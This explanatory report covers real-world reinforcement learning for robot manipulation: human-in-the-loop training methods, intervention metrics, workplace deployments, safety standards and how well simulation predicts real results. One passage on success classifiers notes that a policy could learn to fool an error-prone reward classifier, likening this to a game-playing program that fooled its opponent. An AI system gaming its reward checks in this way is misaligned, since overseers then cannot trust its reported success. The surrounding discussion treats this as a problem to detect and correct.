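Robot arms can now learn from much less experience than those game-playing programs needed, so a person can supervise a whole training run. Most later work builds on HIL-SERL, a system that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. According to Galaxus' *Robots learn faster with human help*, robots trained this way can assemble Ikea shelves, flip a fried egg and use a whip to knock single blocks out of a Jenga tower.

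Training combines five parts:

1. A person demonstrates the task by steering the arm. Later studies typically used 20 demonstrations.
2. A classifier learns to recognise success from camera images, and its output becomes the reward.
3. The arm attempts the task while a separate process keeps improving the policy from stored experience.
4. When the arm gets into trouble, the person takes over with a hand controller, steers it out and gives control back.
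5. A compliant low-level controller carries out the commands and limits how hard the arm pushes.

The learning is off-policy, which means the algorithm can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, such as those in demonstrations, corrections and old attempts. HIL-SERL keeps human data in one store and the arm's online experience in another, puts corrections in both, and samples equally from the two. Suppose 20 demonstrations provide 2,000 steps and the arm has since made 30,000. In a single store, the demonstrations would be only about 6% of the data, and the algorithm would rarely train on a successful attempt early on.

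The policy does not have to copy the person, so it can become faster than the person. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step. With their discount factor of 0.97, the return is about 1.8 for succeeding after 40 steps but only 0.2 after 60. Their policy learned to insert a USB plug and close a bin in fewer steps than the human demonstrations took.

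The success classifier needs to be very accurate because it checks every step, so even a small error rate adds up. Zhao and colleagues note that a classifier with 95% precision on recorded data can still make many mistakes during training. If it mislabeled 1% of failure images as successes, and the errors were independent, it would count 63% of failed 100-step attempts as successes. The policy could then learn to fool the classifier, much as the Road Runner program learned to fool the Blocker. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the operator corrects wrong labels with a foot pedal, and the classifier retrains on the corrections.

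Compliance matters because the arm will hit things while it learns. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, ran their arm in impedance mode, in which it behaves as if a spring connected it to its target position. With a spring stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 1 cm below a tabletop makes the arm press with about 10 newtons. A stiff position controller would keep pushing harder to reach the target. In impedance mode, the force still grows if the policy moves the target deeper, so the software also has to limit the distance between arm and target.

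Most systems also confine the arm to a small box. Zhao and colleagues used a box measuring 7 by 11 by 13 cm for USB insertion. A person still has to watch for damage inside the box.

### How well HIL-SERL works in other laboratories

Several teams have run HIL-SERL on their own robots as a baseline for a new method. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) each cover five tasks on a UR7e arm. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers six tasks, using a Franka arm and a UR5. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers five tasks on a Galaxea arm. The intervention rate in the table is the share of training steps under human control.

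| Test | HIL-SERL success | Imitation learning success | HIL-SERL intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | 100%, after 6 to 70 minutes | 0% to 76%, depending on the task | Not given |
| Lin and colleagues | 84% | Not tested | 54% |
| Deng and colleagues | 81% | 54% | 34% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 58%, after 81 minutes on average | Not tested | 47% |
| Zhao and colleagues, four tasks | 42% | 72% | Varied during training |

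These teams were all promoting a new method and had less reason to tune HIL-SERL, so the figures may understate what it can do. The figures also vary widely, partly because of the type of task. HIL-SERL had the largest advantage over imitation on tasks that needed precise contact. In Deng and colleagues' tests, it inserted a memory module 85% of the time, compared with 10% for a large model trained on 20 demonstrations. Imitation did slightly better at picking up a toy eggplant.

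In Zhao and colleagues' tests, an imitation method called HG-DAgger performed better overall than RL. Objects could move up to 30 cm in each direction and the arm could rotate freely, whereas earlier work had typically allowed less than 10 cm of movement. In a larger space, RL has more to explore before it finds a reward. HG-DAgger also learned from corrections during training, which made it harder to beat than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

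### Learning from imperfect corrections

People do not always correct a robot well. Zhao and colleagues found that operators picked up a decorative Chinese knot in much the same way every time but were inconsistent when hanging it on a small hook. Their method, SiLRI, therefore imitates people closely where they are consistent and relies more on the reward elsewhere. It trains the policy to minimise

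[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s))

Here β(s) is the average action a person would take in state s, estimated from demonstrations and corrections. The multiplier λ works like the one in constrained RL, but has a different value in each state. It rises in states where the policy's action differs from β(s) by more than people's actions vary, and falls in other states. Imitation has three-quarters of the weight when λ is 3 and less than a quarter when λ is 0.3. In a cabinet-opening task, the average λ started above 1 and settled around 0.3, so the policy learned mainly by imitation at first and mainly from the reward later.

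SiLRI learned eight tasks on a UR5 and a Franka arm, and reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. In the knot-hanging task, it succeeded every time after an hour of training, while HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as it copied more of the operators' clumsy movements.

Corrections are even harder on a humanoid. In the tests in *ROVE* (2026), operators use motion capture and a virtual-reality headset to control IRON, a humanoid from the Chinese company XPENG. When the policy is about to fail, a supervisor pauses it, and the operator tries to match the robot's posture before taking over. The operator cannot match it exactly or feel what the robot touches, and so often starts by hesitating or backing away.

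ROVE's training method treats this hesitation as part of the failure and applies the failure penalty at the end of it. It also learns a value function that gives extra weight to outcomes better than it predicted, so good recoveries count for more than clumsy ones. Over three rounds of data collection, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. Training the robot to copy every human correction gave worse results on both tasks than training on the original demonstrations alone. The tests were small, with 20 whiteboard trials and 30 toaster trials for each policy.

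A good correction can also lead the robot to overvalue its mistakes. If a person rescues an attempt and it succeeds, the reward at the end raises the estimated value of the earlier steps, including the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. Liu, Liu and colleagues look for stretches before a takeover where progress went backwards, and lower the estimated value of those steps. Their method achieved an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58% for HIL-SERL, and cut the intervention rate from 47.1% to 32.3%.

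### Letting software take over

Other teams have tried to replace the person who makes the corrections. AutoSERL, a system by Liu, Yu and colleagues, does this with simple geometry and a single demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, software brings it back to within 5 mm. If the arm stops making progress near the object for 20 steps, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. This help ends permanently once the policy completes an attempt with fewer than ten corrections.

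AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials on each of its six tasks. On three tasks that involved hanging an object on a hook, it needed 25 to 35 minutes of training, compared with 48 to 70 for HIL-SERL. However, every attempt in this comparison started from the same arrangement. In the insertion tasks, the arm could move only 3 cm sideways and rotate only about half a degree. A person still labelled the successes.

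Badly designed help can be worse than none. When the team removed the recovery step but kept the software that pulled the arm back to the path, learning was slower than with no automatic help, because the path could lead the arm into a jam. In a drawer-opening test where the help never ended, the policy improved for about 19,500 steps and then got worse. (With at most 300 steps per attempt, that is at least 65 attempts, each starting with a closed drawer.)

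Deng and colleagues' system, UniIntervene, learns when to step in. It estimates how close the arm is to finishing, as a value V between 0 and 1, and compares recent progress with an expected rate ε:

risk = (1 − V) × the sum of (ε − recent change in V) over the last few steps

Older steps count for less. When the risk is high enough, the system looks up a similar past failure and steers the arm towards a good state that followed it.

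Suppose ε is 0.02 and the arm has made no progress for five steps. Ignoring the lower weight on older steps, the risk is 0.08 if V is 0.2 but only 0.01 if V is 0.9. The lower risk makes sense for saving time, since an arm that has nearly finished may need only a small adjustment. But the risk is a poor measure of danger, because a plug may press hardest against its socket when the task is almost complete, and an arm moving quickly towards a fragile object might appear to be making good progress.

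On five tasks, UniIntervene cut the human intervention rate by 57%, from HIL-SERL's 34.3% to 14.6%. Average success rose from 81% to 88% (the paper's headline gain of 8.6% is relative). With 20 trials per task, that is 88 successes in 100 trials instead of 81, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Lin and colleagues' successor system, from October 2026, chooses between three controllers while the policy is learning. It can let the learned policy control the arm, steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a CodePolicy, a task-specific program that combines movements such as reaching and gripping. It also regularly stops helping for a while to test how well the learned policy manages alone. The system reached a success rate of 89.67%, and people controlled only 0.77% of training steps.

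Under the new system, software or a person corrected the arm in 56% of steps, about the same as the 54% that people controlled under HIL-SERL. The system mostly moved this work from people to software. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the team removed the CodePolicy. Someone has to prepare this program for each task, and the intervention rate does not include that work.

As the policy learned to move a ring, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. People still handled emergency takeovers, most of which came early in training.

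### What a falling intervention rate measures

The intervention rate is a reasonable measure of labour but a weak measure of safety, because it counts how long a person steered, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Ten seconds spent straightening a towel adds more to the rate than one second spent preventing a collision.

The intervention rate also depends on when the operator chooses to step in. Zhao and colleagues tell operators not to intervene when the arm first heads in a badly wrong direction, because frequent corrections can make the policy dependent on help. Yin and colleagues' operator took over only when the arm was about to leave its workspace or drop an object. The same policy could have very different intervention rates under these two rules.

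Results from a single laboratory can vary widely too. Deng's and Lin's papers share several authors, the same model of arm and some of the same tasks. HIL-SERL's intervention rate for wiping a whiteboard was 30.5% in the June paper and 63.1% in the October one, and for folding a towel it was 49.8% and 76.6%. A lower rate for one method than another therefore means little unless the same operator tests both under the same rule.

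Yin and colleagues took several of these precautions. They trained a network to predict when the operator would take over, and used its predictions to steer the policy away from those situations. They kept the predictions out of the reward because takeovers reflect the operator's habits as well as risk. On a Franka arm with a 16-joint hand, this cut the final intervention rate for opening a drawer from 11.3% to 1.8%. They then tested the finished policies with the takeover pedal disabled, so the operator could stop the arm but not rescue an attempt. Success rates across five tasks were 85% to 100%, compared with 60% to 83% for the version without the prediction model. There was only one operator, who knew which method was running.

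Even success without help may apply only to a narrow task. Zhao and colleagues moved the objects while the arm was working, with 15 trials for each result:

| Task | Method | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | HG-DAgger | 93% | 7% |
| Close a bin | HIL-SERL | 93% | 33% |
| Close a bin | SiLRI | 100% | 93% |
| Hang a knot | SiLRI | 100% | 53% |

A policy that closes a stationary bin 93% of the time needs little human help, so its intervention rate would be low. That rate doesn't show that the policy will usually fail if somebody nudges the bin.

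These studies mainly report success, training time and intervention rates. A better safety record would count collisions and excessive forces directly and list the reason for each takeover, separating those prompted by danger from those prompted by slow progress.

The missing information matters more when automatic help leaves the person with only the rare emergencies. In Lin and colleagues' longest training run, people controlled about 0.3% of the steps, or roughly 24 seconds out of 131 minutes, but the supervisor had to stay ready throughout. If the supervisor's attention drifted and they missed a dangerous movement, the intervention rate would go down.

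## How have robots trained by reinforcement learning performed at work?

The arms in those training studies mostly practised one task at a time, with objects that a person had put in place. A robot at work has to handle whatever it gets from office workers, customers or a production line.

Large-scale RL on real arms started with simple grasping. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) had seven arms make 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins, taking about 800 robot hours over four months. Software checked whether each attempt had worked, so the arms could run unattended at night. After 28,000 further attempts with the latest policy, the arms picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time.

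### Sorting waste in Google's offices

Several of the same researchers then used RL to train a fleet of wheeled robots, each with one arm, that sorted waste in three office buildings (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023, *Deep RL at Scale*). Each waste station had separate trays for recycling, compost and landfill, and office workers often used the wrong one. The robot received a reward of 1 if it moved a misplaced object to the right tray, and 0 otherwise.

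An untrained robot would almost never earn that reward, so the team combined three sources of experience:

1. **Simulation.** A hand-written program that grasped objects about 20% of the time provided the first examples, both in simulation and on real robots. RL then continued in simulation, with a neural network making the images look more realistic.
2. **Practice stations.** Twenty robots worked at 20 stations in "robot classrooms". They learned 15 tasks together, from picking up any object to full sorting, so that success at the easy tasks would lead to some success at the hard ones.
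3. **Offices.** Twenty-three robots served 30 stations that people used in their normal working day. The team recreated common office scenes in the classrooms, where the robots could practise them repeatedly.

The team used data from all three sources to train one policy. They collected about a week of new data at a time, retrained the policy on an equal mix of real and simulated experience, and sent the best version back to the robots.

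The training set included 9,527 hours of robot experience. Robots made 540,000 attempts in the classrooms but only 32,500 in the offices, about 6% of the real-world total, because an office robot had to wait for people to throw things away. People used images to label every classroom attempt as a success or failure, and occasionally reshuffled the waste.

The policy also had help from a conventional vision system. A separate network, trained on 30,000 labelled images, found the misplaced objects and marked each with a dot whose colour showed the correct tray. The team tested the design on nine difficult scenes copied from the offices:

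| Version | Misplaced objects sorted |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 84% |
| No memory of earlier images | 70% |
| No real-world training data | 67% |
| No coloured dots | 59% |
| No real-world data and a poor starting policy | 46% |

Removing the dots that marked what to move reduced the robot's performance more than removing all the real-world experience. Much of the performance therefore depended on the ordinary supervised learning used to place the dots. The robot learned how to move the objects through RL.

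### Why the offices were harder

The robots did just as well in a new building when the waste was familiar. The team arranged similar test scenes in the classrooms and at one station in each building, and the success rates were 92.7% and 93%. The results were much worse with the waste that office workers actually left:

| Period | Station visits | Reduction in misplaced waste, by weight |
|---|---|---|
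| August 2021 to February 2022 | 51 | 52% |
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 15 | 53% |
| May to August 2022 | 277 | 39% |

The pandemic kept many people away during the first two periods. When more of them returned, the robots encountered overflowing trays, spilled liquids and packaging too large to grip. The 39% figure is therefore the best guide to normal use.

The 84% from the classrooms counts objects, while this figure measures weight, so the two are not directly comparable. Suppose people misplace nine wrappers weighing 10 grams each and one box weighing 110 grams. A robot that moves all the wrappers but not the box has sorted 90% of the objects but only 45% of the weight.

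The table also covers only 343 visits, while Herzog and colleagues report 3,803 for the whole 14-month deployment. The larger number fits the 32,500 office attempts better, at about nine attempts per visit, so the team probably weighed the waste on only some visits.

Partial success is still useful in this job because a robot that fails to pick something up usually leaves the tray no worse than before. But Herzog and colleagues do not report how often the office robots got stuck or needed a person's help, so it is unclear how much work the fleet saved.

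### How π∗0.6 learns from its own attempts

The company Physical Intelligence started with a much more capable policy, its vision-language-action model π0.6, which had already learned many tasks from demonstrations. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version improved with an RL method called RECAP.

In RECAP, the robot first attempts a task hundreds of times. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes, as in HIL-SERL. RECAP then retrains the model on the whole batch, rather than updating the policy while the robot is working, and can repeat the process.

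The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. In a successful attempt, the value of a situation is therefore the negative of the number of steps left. A second network learns to predict this value from the camera images and the instruction.

RECAP then compares how much progress the robot made with how long it took. This quantity is called the advantage, and during training on a task it covers 50 steps at a time:

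advantage = (predicted steps left now − predicted steps left 50 steps later) − 50

Suppose the network predicts that the robot has 1,000 steps left:

| Predicted steps left, 50 steps later | Advantage | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | +50 | The robot found a faster way |
| 950 | 0 | Progress was as expected |
| 980 | −30 | The robot hesitated |
| 1,100 | −150 | The robot dropped something |

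A value network helps to find the cause of a failure that only becomes obvious later. If a robot grips the filter holder of an espresso machine at a bad angle, it may not fail until it tries to insert the holder. A good value network would predict a longer or failed attempt as soon as the robot gripped the holder badly.

Software labels the actions with the highest advantages, usually the top 40%, "positive" and the rest "negative". The model then learns to produce both kinds of action, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

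This makes the last stage of RL look a lot like imitation learning, which is easier to apply to a large model. Many other RL algorithms need the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for π∗0.6 because of how it generates movements. Amin and colleagues tried two alternatives, including a variant of PPO, on the same T-shirt data, and both achieved much lower throughput.

RECAP labels every human correction as positive, on the assumption that the expert always corrects well. The humanoid tests in *ROVE* cast doubt on this, because operators often began their corrections by hesitating or backing away.

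### Coffee, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues mainly measured throughput, the number of successes per hour. It rises if the robot works faster or fails less often. A robot that takes three minutes per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time completes 16 tasks an hour. It completes 27 if each attempt takes two minutes and 90% succeed.

The table compares the final policies with versions that had learned each task from demonstrations only:

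| Task | Time limit | Attempts used for RL | Throughput | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 600, without corrections | Up 50% | Over 90% |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450, plus 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414, plus 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Over 90% |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | 1,200, plus 720 with corrections | Doubled | About 90% for folding and labelling |

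The failure rate roughly halved on the espresso and button-up shirt tasks. On the box task, throughput fell after the first round of training, then doubled after the second, so a company that stopped after one round could have ended up with a worse robot.

The T-shirt result is the best evidence for RL itself, because the robot improved without new human corrections. In the espresso and box tasks, some of the gain may have come from such corrections. Another test used RL to stop the robot from folding a shirt with its collar facing down, and the final policy succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this to RL alone, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment.

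By the end, the robot folded T-shirts almost as fast as the expert who had collected the demonstrations. But the expert was operating the robot remotely, and a person folding by hand would probably be much faster.

The robots also worked for long periods outside these tests. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a web article about the model, reports that one robot assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory and another folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home. According to the article, the espresso robot ran from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. (18 hours), but the paper gives 13 hours. The article also gives a success rate above 90% for every task, while the paper gives that rate for every task except the harder laundry.

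A robot can run without interruption and still fail at some boxes. At a 90% success rate, completing 59 boxes would take about 66 attempts, six or seven of which would fail. Many of those failures might do little harm, because most failures in the box tests came from running out of time, and a box finished late is still usable if it doesn't hold up the rest of the line.

The version published in a robotics conference's proceedings (Amin, 2026) repeats the main results. But the company ran the tests itself, and the evidence for the long runs comes from its own accounts. The robots still needed people to label attempts, correct mistakes and reset the task during training.

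In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published reports from two firms using its models commercially. Weave's robots fold clothes at a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Remote staff at both firms step in when a robot has trouble. One of Ultra's robots worked a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of the time and the shift lasted eight hours, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes.

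The performance charts label these models as supervised fine-tuning, which means they learned the jobs by imitation, so their results aren't evidence about RL. The results suggest that imitation learning with some remote help is already good enough for paid work, so RL is worth adding only if it makes the robots faster or reduces the help they need.

### 1,000 successful trials

*RL-100* (Lei, Li et al., 2025) reports the highest success rates. Its eight tasks included folding towels and boxes, pouring, unscrewing a nut and operating a juice machine. Training began with human demonstrations, continued with RL on recorded attempts and ended with a short period of RL on the robot itself. During the second stage, software accepted a change to the policy only if a learned model predicted a clear improvement.

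| Training completed | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 68% |
| RL on recorded attempts | 92% |
| RL on the robot | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from recorded attempts, which the team could reuse without further risk to the robot. The final stage removed the remaining failures but was the most demanding, because people had to approve and reset the attempts. Collecting data for all the tasks took just under 100 hours, including 12.5 hours of human demonstrations.

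The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 trials, counting both a standard version and a faster one. Most tasks had 50 trials with each version, and a policy that fails several percent of the time could still succeed 50 times in a row. The strongest single result was 250 successful towel folds in 250 attempts.

The team did not test the faster version on removing oranges from the juice machine. The arm's position could jump suddenly during that task, and the faster version was more sensitive to noise, so the team judged the test unsafe. The perfect record therefore does not include the combination of task and policy that the team considered most likely to cause trouble.

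The success rate also fell when conditions changed, averaging 90% with variations such as pouring water instead of nuts or folding an unfamiliar towel. Pouring into a new container worked only 60% of the time, even after one to three more hours of training. The policies succeeded in 96% of trials in which people pulled at the objects or blocked the arm.

Outside the laboratory, Lei and colleagues demonstrated their robot in a shopping mall. By their own account, it made orange juice for passing customers for about seven hours without a failure and without retraining for the new location. The number of drinks would be more informative than the number of hours, because the robot cannot make mistakes while it has no orders.

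### On a factory line

Factories are usually more predictable settings for RL than offices or malls. In November 2025, the Chinese company AgiBot (2025) announced that its robots were using RL on a pilot production line at Longcheer Technology, an electronics manufacturer. AgiBot called it the first application of real-world RL in industrial robotics.

Payne's *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics* (2025) reports AgiBot's claim that its robots can learn new skills within tens of minutes and then keep working without any loss of performance. The training time is plausible, because laboratory arms have learned precise tasks about as quickly. Showing that performance does not decline would require long-term production records. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) also attributes its description of the system to AgiBot, so the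 claims in all three accounts rest on the company's announcement.

In April 2026, AgiBot (2026) announced further work at Longcheer, where several of its G2 robots had joined people on the tablet production lines. A Longcheer manager said in a statement carried by AAP that the integration had taken four months.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes a test on one of these lines from 23 to 28 June. Eight robots worked around the clock, loading, unloading and moving parts with an accuracy of 1 mm. If all eight ran for six full days, they worked about 1,150 robot hours, far more than in the other factory and mall demonstrations. The reported 100% success rate was for telling good products from defective ones, so it does not measure how often the robots dropped a part or stopped the line.

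It is also unclear whether AgiBot used RL to train the robots for this job. Loading and unloading parts is a common task for conventional robots, and AgiBot could have used imitation learning or ordinary programming for much of it. The June test is therefore better evidence that the robots can do factory work than that RL can train them for it.

### Fences, force limits and stop buttons

A robot at work can injure someone even if it completes nearly every task. Its safety depends heavily on protections that still work when the policy makes a mistake. Herzog and colleagues gave their waste-sorting robots three:

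- **A restricted workspace.** The policy worked by scoring many candidate movements and choosing one of the best. The software only offered it arm positions in a box around the trays, and base positions in a rectangle in front of the station.
- **Collision checks.** The robot used its depth sensors to map its surroundings, and stopped a movement before any part except the fingers would hit something on the map.
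- **A force limit.** All motion stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, roughly the weight of a 700-gram object.

These limits guard against different failures. The wrist sensor would not register the robot's base bumping into someone's leg, so the collision map had to prevent that. The robot had to touch things with its fingers to do its job, so the fingers needed the force limit.

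Such a low limit works for handling light rubbish but would probably be impractical for locking a filter holder into an espresso machine. Amin and colleagues do not describe the fences, force limits or stop buttons around their robots. During training in the RL-100 project, a person could end an attempt early for safety.

The main standard for factories is ISO 10218. Its 2025 revision took nearly eight years and was the first major one since 2011, according to *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), an announcement by the automation trade association A3. The Robot Report explains that Part 1 covers the robot's design, and Part 2 covers how a company installs and uses it, including safeguards and risk assessment.

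The new version states its functional safety requirements explicitly (OEM Magazine, 2025). These requirements cover the parts that a protection depends on, such as the circuit that stops the arm when someone presses the stop button or opens a gate in the fence. The new version also adds cybersecurity requirements, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* notes that it incorporates ISO's previously separate rules for robots that work close to people.

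A company cannot meet those rules just by buying a "collaborative" robot. IDEC, a supplier of industrial controls, explains that only the whole application, including the objects the robot handles and the program it runs, can qualify as collaborative. For example, an arm that is safe to stand beside when it carries a sponge may be dangerous when it carries a knife.

A learned policy would presumably count as part of that program. If engineers retrained it every week, as Google's team did, they would have to either reassess the application each time or show that it was safe whatever the policy did. The second option is more practical, but it requires limits that work independently of the policy.

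The standard probably does not cover most of the workplaces described here. Part 1 applies only to industrial robots, according to ANSI, although its principles can be useful for other robots. Part 2 appears to exclude places open to the public (ISO, 2025). The standard should therefore apply to robots assembling boxes or tablets in a factory, but probably not to one folding laundry in a home or making juice in a mall, where a child could reach towards a moving arm.

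## How well do simulated scores predict real performance?

Companies that retrain a policy often cannot repeat months of real testing for each new version, so they use simulation to decide which version to try on the machine. According to *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), developers of driving systems commonly test in simulation first, then on closed tracks and finally on public roads.

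Simulated scores might predict how often a policy will succeed in reality, or they might only rank policies correctly. Ranking is easier, because a simulator that scores every policy 20 points too low still puts the best one first. But a ranking isn't enough to judge safety, which depends on how often the chosen policy fails.

The score can mislead for four main reasons:

- The simulator gets the physics or the sensors wrong.
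- Other road users follow a recording and do not react.
- The machine encounters different conditions at work from those in the test.
- The reward leaves out something that matters.

These errors can also make a policy look worse than it is. Baidu's driving software had more collisions in the cruder test, with replayed traffic, than in the test with traffic that reacted to it.

### OpenAI's robot hands

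Physics errors are especially troublesome when a robot has to handle objects. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI to turn a block to a requested orientation. Each time the block reached its target, the hand received a new target, until it dropped the block. All the training took place in simulation, which produced about two years of experience per hour.

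The simulator was a rough copy of the hand. It applied force directly to the joints, although tendons move the real ones, and it treated every contact as rigid. The team made up for this with domain randomisation, which means training a policy in many versions of a simulator with different properties. The policy then cannot depend on any one version being right. For each attempt, the software drew new values from ranges such as these:

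| Property | Range, relative to the standard value |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 95% to 105% |
| Mass of the object and the parts of the hand | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Motor force | 75% to 150% |

The team also added sensor noise, delays and small random pushes, and varied the lighting, colours and camera positions in the images used to train the vision system.

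If the real block has only 85% of the friction that the engineers estimated, a policy trained only at the estimated value may grip too lightly, but a randomised one has been trained with both more and less friction. The network also had a memory, so it could adapt during an attempt. For example, the first few movements might reveal how heavy the block was.

Some sensors were too hard to simulate, even with random noise added. Readings from the fingertip pressure sensors depended on air pressure and temperature as well as touch, so the team did not give them to the policy.

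The median run had 50 successful turns in simulation and 13 on the real hand. If every turn were equally likely to fail, these medians would correspond to failure rates of about 1.4% per turn in simulation and 5.2% on the real hand. A test of single turns would then show a difference of only about four percentage points, even though the median run is about three-quarters shorter on the real hand.

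The next year, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used the same model of hand to solve the puzzle. Existing software computed the moves, and the learned policy carried them out. This time the training software automatically widened the ranges of the randomized settings, so the simulated worlds became steadily harder.

The team also measured one of the simulator's errors directly by sending the same commands to the real and simulated hands while they moved freely. The joints ended up in visibly different positions. In the old simulator, the two outer joints of each finger moved by about the same amount, whereas in the real hand the joint nearer the palm bent first. Adding simulated tendons and pulleys and tuning them to match the recorded movements improved performance significantly, so domain randomisation did not remove the need for an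 accurate model.

Engineers manually set the maximum torque of each motor in the real robot hand because this prevented breakages better than their automated methods did.

Later robot hands have needed less special equipment. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes a hand that turned objects in an open laboratory, without the cage that surrounded OpenAI's hand.

*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can accurately model everything that affects a car's motion. In its method, the simulation-trained policy drives a simple virtual car, while other software keeps the real car's motion matched to the virtual car's. The policy therefore never has to deal with the real car's dynamics directly.

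### Can a simulator rank real robots?

OpenAI trained policies in simulation and tested them in the real world. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did the reverse in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They took policies trained on real data and tested them in a simulator called SIMPLER, or SimplerEnv. They wanted the simulator to be just realistic enough to show which policy was better.

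First, they replayed recorded commands on the simulated arm and adjusted its stiffness and damping until it followed the real arm's path. They then placed a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and matched the colours and textures of the objects and the arm to real images.

The simulated arm's appearance strongly affected some policies. Octo-Base never picked up a can when the arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the matched versions. RT-1-X was less sensitive. The team tested this prediction by wrapping the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more.

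Li and colleagues used two measures of how well the simulator predicted real results. The correlation is 1 if real success rates rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ranking mistakes are:

MMRV = average over policies i of the largest |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| among the policies j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of i

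Here R is the real success rate, and a policy with no ranking mistakes contributes zero. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 75% and 30%. If the simulator swaps the top two, the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. If it swaps the bottom two, the MMRV is (0 + 0.45 + 0.45)/3, or 0.30. The second score is higher because the swapped policies differ more in real performance, so that mistake could lead a developer to choose a much worse policy.

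The table gives averages for six policies on three types of task with a Google robot:

| Test | Correlation with real success | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded actions | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| Simulation with random appearances | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| Simulation matched to real images | 0.924 | 0.056 |

The open-loop test in the first row was a poor guide to which robot would work. The table also shows that randomising appearances during training can make a policy more robust, but doing so during testing penalised policies that were sensitive to scenes unlike the real one.

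The correlation of 0.924 is less impressive than it looks. Three of the six policies were versions of the same model, saved at the start of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. Almost any sensible test should rank a barely trained policy below a fully trained one. Most of the tasks also involved rigid objects, which are the easiest to simulate.

### Harder comparisons in 2026

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports a harder test, which compared five recent vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real results for each kind of change to the tasks. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order in both, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

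| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's simulated ranking of the models matched their real-world ranking perfectly when the wording of the instructions changed, but was useless for predicting it when the lighting or image quality changed. A simulator may therefore predict real performance well under one kind of change and poorly under another.

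For SIMPLER, the ordinary correlation was 0.402, less than half the figure from 2024. The retest used different tasks, a different robot and models that were probably closer in ability, so the lower figure does not show that the original result was wrong. But a developer cannot assume that the original accuracy will carry over to a new set-up.

Chance also affects these rankings. Each model had five real attempts per task and type of change, or about 45 for each column of the table. If a model's true success rate were 50%, its measured rate would typically be off by about seven points, enough to reverse the order of two similar models.

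Giving each model extra training on a small amount of simulated data raised REALM's average rank correlation between simulated and real performance from 0.70 to 0.875. Too much of this training can hide how well a model copes with new situations, because the model starts to repeat fixed movements.

Scores from newer simulators also reportedly match real scores well. *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, gives a correlation of 0.84 between the two for a model trained only on real data.

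Some teams now replace the physics engine with a world model, a neural network that generates the next camera image from the robot's latest action. *RoboWorld* (2026) used one to test eight policies in about 100 hours on a single graphics processor. Its ranking of the policies closely matched a leaderboard based on real robots, and the match improved with more trials.

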